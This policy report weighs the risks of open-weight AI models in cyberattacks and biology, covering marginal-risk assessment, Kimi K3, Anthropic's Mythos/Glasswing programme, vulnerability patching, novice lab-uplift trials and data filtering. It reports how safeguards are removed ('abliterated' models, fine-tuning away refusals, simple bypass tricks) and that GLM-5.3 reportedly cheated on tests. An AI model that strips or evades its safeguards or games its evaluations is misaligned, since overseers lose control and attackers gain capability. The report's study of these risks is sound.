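Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the strongest general case for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that critics should judge a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to write a phishing email, for example, critics should compare it with the templates, search engines and closed models that criminals already have.

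Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out how to assess the risk that open models add. An analyst names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst then presents evidence of what the open model adds, estimates how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that many studies of misuse had left out some of these steps, so the research did not yet establish how much risk open models added.

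As a formula, which simplifies their method, marginal risk is:

*M = R(with release) − R(without release)*

When open models were far behind closed ones, the second term was often nearly as large as the first, because anyone could already use a better closed model and defenders had known about its abilities for a year or more. Both become less true as open models approach the frontier.

It is hard to judge how much K3 added in cyber because the answer depends on the baseline. The best US models are much better at cyber, so K3 seems to add nothing compared with them, but their safeguards get in an attacker's way. A better baseline is the most an attacker could do before K3 without being refused or noticed, and GLM-5.2 is a reasonable measure of that. K3 scored 8 percentage points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further in the simulated network, a real but modest increase.

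A short lag also shortens the adaptation buffer, so many organizations will not have fixed their software by the time the open-weight model arrives.

Small additions can also build up, and assessing one model at a time would miss this, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of the next three models completed six more steps of the simulated network attack than the last, up to the full 32, the average number of steps completed would rise from K3's 17 to 32, even though each model's addition would have looked about as modest as K3's.

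If a competitor will publish an equally capable model in four months, a developer that publishes now brings the danger forward by four months but doesn't create it. This argument is sound for a single developer, but every developer can use it to excuse its own release, so a government that could bind all of them should consider the combined effect of their releases. The US government cannot bind Moonshot, so American releases should be judged by the risk they add to what K3 already poses. An American open-weight model no more dangerous than K3 would add little risk, and it would give American companies an alternative to a Chinese model. An open-weight model as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models would add much more risk.

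### What a developer can still do after release

A developer can't take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. UK AISI explains in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, written before K3, that taking down the download page can still slow the spread. Publishing a safer and better replacement can also help, because users may lose interest in the old model. A replacement is unlikely to attract someone who wants the old model because it is dangerous.

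Most built-in protections don't last either. A user can delete a content filter that comes with the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI found that users can undo current versions of this training in minutes with a few dozen examples. A criminal may not need to do this themselves. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, copies with the refusals already removed, and many are available on Hugging Face.

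Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because users can't recover knowledge the model never had. In research by UK AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as protections added later, with no significant loss of performance. Filtering enormous datasets is expensive, and filters make mistakes. Filtering is also harder in cybersecurity than in virology, because ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Moonshot nevertheless tried something similar with Kimi 3.1, the model whose restrictions Buterin supported.

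UK AISI rates data filtering and full-access audits as two of the most important measures. In a full-access audit, testers get the weights before the public does and retrain the model to be as harmful as they can make it, so they learn roughly what attackers could do with it. Testing only through the model's normal interface may miss this. K3's testers ran only a selection of their cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they had no power to delay the release.

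Krikorian thinks people exaggerate how much control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. A closed developer can revoke access, but only from its own customers, and he argues that the dangerous people were never customers. He is right about anyone for whom an existing open-weight model is good enough. But someone who wants abilities that K3 lacks still has to either use a closed model, whose developer can refuse or report them, or steal the weights. The power to revoke access therefore becomes less useful as open models catch up.

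### Who profits from each position

Nvidia gains when more companies run their own models, because it can sell chips to customers beyond a handful of large developers. This is true even if the model is Chinese, and Nvidia's *Kimi K3* page lists its Blackwell chips as the supported hardware. Amodei's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China would reduce Nvidia's sales, so the interests of Nvidia and Anthropic, his company, conflict on more than open weights. Many other signatories rent out computing power or build products on open models. They would also benefit from the letter's requests that the government expand start-ups' access to computing and invest in shared training data and tools.

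Anthropic sells access to models that customers can't download. Its valuation reached $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Cheap open-weight models threaten that business. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also rely on selling closed models. OpenAI has also argued the other side, joining Anthropic in warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, according to a report from the same month cited by Tom's Hardware.

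Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many people in these companies sincerely believe what they say about safety, but he fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides who may compete. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that US companies called for slower development just as Chinese models undercut their prices. But the timing is weak evidence of self-interest, because a more capable open-weight model is both a stronger competitor and a more dangerous tool. Tests by bodies that sell neither models nor chips, such as UK AISI and CAISI, are a better guide to the danger than either side's motives.

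### US policy to December 2026

By early December the federal government had not restricted private use of Chinese open-weight models or required anyone to test such a model before publishing it. Most of the dates and terms in this table come from MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

| Measure | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June | Developers may give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners | Signed; participation is voluntary |
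| Exclusion of open-weight models | Leaves them out of the testing programme under that order | Reported in August; not officially published |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bars Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stops agencies buying software that relies on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October; referred to committee |
| American AI Security Act | Requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release | Introduced in the House on 10 November; referred to two committees |

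The order expressly rules out using the programme as a licensing system. On 4 August White House officials told AI companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering American open-weight models. Both accounts may be right, but the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

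Leaving out American open models matters more than leaving out Chinese ones. Chinese developers would have had to volunteer, and the government can test their models once they are public. But without the American open models, the government would check closed models, which developers can still correct after release, and skip the ones they cannot correct. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach and said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

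Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory reviews of powerful AI models before their release. He announced two bills on 18 September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that he introduced them that day, but he had only announced them. Under one, the American AI Security Act, developers would give the NSA access to a model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

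The bill resembles Amodei's testing proposal and has the same gap, because an American law can't require a Chinese company to submit a model it publishes from China. The China FIREWALL Act is narrower. It would protect government systems from flaws in the models but would not affect private companies or criminals. Members of both parties introduced a bill with a similar aim in June 2025, as The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reported.

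Neither of Gottheimer's bills had passed by early December, and both will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in November but haven't settled how they will handle AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about those from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard.

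The White House has taken a similarly mixed approach. On 24 November an official told Reuters that the administration strongly supported open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. The same month, officials discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made that appeal on 2 December.

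## Claude Mythos Preview: giving defenders access first

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. Three months earlier, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was considerably better at hacking than K3, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It gave selected organizations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. Some of this was already public because a draft blog post had leaked through a misconfigured publishing system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning that coming models would exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

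Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. Ordinary customers pay for that skill, so the company could not easily sell it without the hacking ability.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them.

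Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic later expanded the group by about 150 organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says these organizations were in more than 15 countries.

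### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Software defenders can make unusually good use of a head start. A patch, a change to the code that removes a flaw, protects everyone who installs it against attacks on that flaw, however many attackers there are and whatever models they have. Because a publisher has to write each patch only once, fifty organizations can protect billions of people, as long as those people, or whoever runs their devices, install the patches.

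One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a free encryption library used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so that a fake bank site would look genuine.

A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how such a flaw gets repaired. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then receive a detailed report and take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Following a long-standing industry convention, Anthropic usually publishes the details about 45 days after the patch, or 90 days after discovery if there is no patch.

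The maintainers of wolfSSL had fixed the certificate flaw by 22 May, but the library is built into other companies' products. Each manufacturer has to add the new version to its own software, and each owner then has to install the update. That can take a hospital months, and a router whose maker has gone out of business may never get the patch.

The 45 days are meant to give users time to update. In an open-source project, however, the patch is public and can show an attacker where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. GLM-5.3 exploited this gap in Epoch AI's Firefox tests. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome send out updates weekly.

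Some of these attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed that flaw on 27 October, so similar attacks should now be harder. The researchers spent roughly $100,000 attacking Chrome, about as much as they spent on Firefox, and failed. They warn that a better model or better instructions might succeed, and they advise developers to keep fixes private until the fixes are ready to ship. Keeping source code secret offers limited protection, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can use a Windows update to work out what Microsoft changed.

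### Thousands found, hundreds fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the flaws its partners found had been fixed in total. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, which suggests at least some partners were keeping up.

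More is known about open-source software, where Anthropic ran the search itself. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and found that about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its vulnerability disclosures. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its figures for 22 May, so they can be compared with those for November.

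| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, while the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers fixed about three a day between the two dates. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no new flaws. The two-week average for patching a serious flaw presumably covers only patched flaws, and most are still waiting.

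The four-year figure is probably too pessimistic. About five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in Anthropic's records, so most of the 629 seem to have come in the last two months. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss these fixes. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some will be false alarms that need no patch.

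Even so, maintainers' time clearly limits how quickly flaws are fixed. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, partly because other people had been sending them poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down. Businesses have moved faster on their own code, which their staff can fix without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. Customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

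### Could other models have found the same flaws?

Withholding Mythos Preview kept little from attackers if cheap, widely available models could find the same flaws. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and longtime security writer, takes this view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He calls the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true", describes Glasswing as a very good publicity move, and objects that Anthropic asks the public to trust results it won't publish in detail.

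Some of Anthropic's own records support him. VulnCheck found several cases in which maintainers seem to have released a patch before Anthropic reported the flaw. For example, the company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though it says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

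Outside tests suggest that the difference was real in April. The security company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In a UK AISI test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, compared with one for Kimi K3, which was later tested on the same network. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

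These results don't settle whether a small model could find one particular flaw. Finding a flaw in a few lines of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than searching a whole operating system for it, and turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, in which researchers gave the model public information about a recent Chrome flaw and a second known flaw. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. This is a risk for anyone who hasn't installed the patches, but the model did not have to discover either flaw.

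### How long the head start lasted

The best estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in cyber skills when K3 came out comes from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and looked for older closed models with similar results.

The first part used 70 short tasks, such as breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 normally require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

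The second part used longer attacks, including the 32-step one. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. The published range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2, but V4 Pro was probably further behind on long attacks. In unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, UK AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

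The study judged expert skill on only eight tasks, and UK AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had only a few. As in the K3 tests, no one was defending the simulated networks. The researchers did not try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may have slightly underestimated them. Most importantly for Glasswing, the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview. The institute said it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would repeat the large improvement that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

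At the developers' advertised rates, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repeated attempts can make up for a model's unreliability, but they won't help with a step it can never do.

Other estimates are similar, although they cover different models and tests.

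| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 291 tasks | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The Lyptus figure comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and the last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

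Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Glasswing. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. On ExploitBench, the Chrome test that CAISI used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards.

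Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for tighter controls on Chinese access to chips, so its comparison deserves some caution. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber, and Epoch AI's Firefox attacks show that it can do serious work. ExploitBench measures only one skill, which is a better reason for doubt. Epoch AI's index combines several tests, and a lag of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of the model's scores may also come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model carry out multistage attacks but also break its instructions in other tests.

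Defenders therefore had about four months before attackers could download a model that was as good as Mythos Preview at writing attacks, and probably longer before one matched it in every area. That was enough time for Mozilla to ship hundreds of fixes, but far too little for the volunteers, who had patched only a few hundred open-source flaws by the time GLM-5.3 came out. More people to write and test patches would have helped the volunteers more than another four months.

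### Defenders whom the safeguards blocked

Selective access also disadvantages defenders who are not selected. In July, for example, Hugging Face's investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after Claude's safeguards blocked much of their work.

By May, Anthropic had already begun a partial remedy, the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. But companies have to apply, and one that has just discovered intruders in its systems has little time to do so and may not have known in advance that it would need to.

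Open weights avoided this problem. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short cyber tasks, but investigators rarely need the strongest offensive capabilities. They can also run the model privately, which matters after a break-in because the evidence may include stolen passwords and customers' records.

Faster verification, or advance approval of emergency investigators, could also have let Hugging Face use Claude. Until developers can reliably offer either, open-weight models are a useful backup, and a policy that removed them would deprive defenders as well as criminals.

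### OpenAI's tiers and the question of who chooses

OpenAI began releasing its own strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, first to a limited set of organizations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Ament and colleagues mention Daybreak alongside Glasswing as a way of giving defenders early access.

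OpenAI's approach lets ordinary customers use the model for everything else immediately. It also depends on its safeguards, because an attacker who gets around them has one of the best hacking models in the world. Anthropic didn't have to rely on safeguards in April because outsiders could not use Mythos Preview. In May it said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

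By autumn the two companies' approaches had become very similar. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers of access. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and all three include Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks. Members of Project Glasswing move to a tier called Specialized Access. The expanded program should help companies in Hugging Face's position, provided they apply before they are attacked.

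In both programmes, the developer decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic's first choices were sensible if the aim was to protect as many people as quickly as possible, because Apple, Google and Microsoft can send a patch to billions of devices. However, all the launch partners it named were American, and several sell AI or security products. Their smaller competitors had to wait for access. Buterin's complaint that limits on users create second-class citizens applies to these programmes even when a developer chooses carefully. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such work. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the body would still have to deny some people access.

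Some of those left out could be worse off for a time. When a large company uses Mythos to find an old flaw and publishes the fix, customers who update are safer. But attackers can now read about a flaw that may have been unknown to everyone before, and anyone slow to update is still exposed to it.

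## Biology: where defence takes years

A software company can send a finished patch to billions of devices within days. A vaccine against a new virus takes much longer, because researchers have to test it on volunteers, factories have to make it, and someone has to inject every dose. An attacker who releases a virus needs none of these steps. The case for restricting AI models is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, if the models do make such attacks easier.

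### Why an attacker could be faster

In July 2026 Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply to the open-weights letter. In it, he worried that capable models might let people quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take several years even in the best case, and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. US regulators authorized the first of those vaccines sooner than that, in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But by then Covid-19 had killed more than a million people, and most of the world was still waiting for a dose.

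Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that attackers and vaccine developers need much of the same knowledge. AI could therefore speed up research for both, but would do less to shorten a vaccine's trials, production and delivery.

Amodei presents the asymmetry between attack and defence as a worry and wants models tested before release to settle the question. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how long a defence would take to deploy.

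Critics mostly dispute that an attack would be quick. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is much harder than it looks on paper. Experiments fail, and working out why is a skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit that studies long-term risks, says that few people want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Even OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which announced new safeguards, called access to laboratories and materials a barrier, though not an absolute one.

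These objections explain why biological attacks have been so rare. They are less reassuring about the future, because a model that could diagnose failed experiments would give would-be attackers some of the skill they lack. They also don't address the second half of Amodei's claim, that defence is slow. Violent groups do consult AI. According to University of Cambridge research described in the Irish Times, members of the militant group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosives. Explosives are much easier to make than a pandemic virus, but most of these models were closed, and their developers forbid such use.

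### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

AI models already do better than most specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in an experiment. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while novices with AI scored 28%, well below the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone.

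A written test doesn't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question. The experiment randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

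For eight weeks, participants worked in an equipped laboratory on five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a virus not known to cause disease. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, and they had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

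| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The top row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance. The difference in that row could easily be due to chance. The AI group did finish growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all five tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

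The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a moderate one. To complete the core sequence, a participant had to succeed at three tasks in a row. If each task had a 40% chance of success, independently of the others, only about 6% of participants would finish. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few finishers, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

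One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't tell. SecureBio and the research organization RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that incorrect advice was common, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct bad advice in a later model more easily than they can teach someone practical laboratory skills.

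The trial also differed from a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, build a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make an attacker's work harder. But they had only 39 four-hour sessions, while a determined group could keep trying for years. The trial measured the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one term in the earlier formula for expected harm. It couldn't show whether AI would also increase the number of attempts by leading more people to try.

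Most importantly, the trial did not test any 2026 model. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that o3 had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so a high test score didn't translate into much practical help in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with newer models, so it is unknown whether that is still true.

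The limited evidence on newer models comes largely from their developers. In its June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its finding about well-resourced groups is weak evidence about novices. Jason Hausenloy, who works on these risks at the Center for AI Safety, told The Irish Times in September that he expected biology to have its own "Mythos moment" within a year, though no experiment yet confirms his forecast.

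### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it, to try to find out what the most capable attacker could do with the weights (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for answering dangerous requests, and it soon refused almost none of them, with no loss of general ability. Then they trained it further on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. OpenAI never released the altered model.

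OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that it had not reached High, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company published the weights.

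This resembles the full-access audits that UK AISI favours, but it has gaps. Wallace and colleagues gave the model fairly simple tools, so better tools might later improve its performance. They didn't retrain the rival open-weight models in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. Wallace and colleagues want developers to weigh a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk, because small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

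Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI measured the model against its own framework and made the release decision without outside oversight. SecureBio ran tests but had no say over the release, so its involvement only partly answers this objection. Careful testing by one developer also does little if others skip it, and Petropoulos and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

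The method also doesn't help a developer whose model fails. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as having High capability in biology a month before it released gpt-oss. It could safely publish an open-weight model with that rating only if it removed the dangerous knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most promising way to do that is to keep the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments behind UK AISI's high rating of data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

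Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. This cleared more than 90% of the data with very little computation. A small AI model then classified the rest to select which documents to remove. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% to 9% of the total. Both versions used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

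O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on related but harmless biology. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models largely resisted this over 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred.

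That attack took only 17 hours on two advanced chips, so an attacker could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The harmless collection of texts and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one would need rare expertise. They don't know how much such a collection would improve an attack.

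Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the questions came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters less if the attacker could easily find the information and read it, and more if the model can explain or combine technical papers that a novice wouldn't understand.

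The method also may not work on much larger models, which can infer facts they haven't memorized. OpenAI had tried a milder version with gpt-oss, using about half the usual amount of some biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that this made little difference to the model's biological ability. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn most of what it needs from half the data, and O'Brien's team aimed to remove nearly all of it.

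To hinder legitimate researchers less, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could train a filtered model and then let approved scientists connect it to a database of the sensitive material. An open-weight developer can't control who connects its model to such a database, but it can still publish a filtered model that is useful for nearly everything else.

### Five defences and what slows them down

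None of these measures affects a model that someone has already published without them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough and that governments need several, including checks on biological materials. Firm timetables are hard to find for most of the main defences, so this table shows why each defence takes time.

| Defence | What takes the time | Status in 2026 |
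|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Passing laws and improving the software that recognizes dangerous sequences | Largely voluntary in the United States, with a stricter federal standard due in October |
| Monitoring for pathogens | Building a network that collects and tests samples | New UK funding |
| Vaccines and treatments | Trials, manufacture and delivery | Several years at best, according to Amodei; a new UK laboratory aims to speed up development |
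| Clean indoor air | Fitting equipment in one building after another | Research funded by Balvi, among others |
| Protective equipment | Buying stock, storing it and replacing it when it expires | Toner and others propose larger stockpiles |

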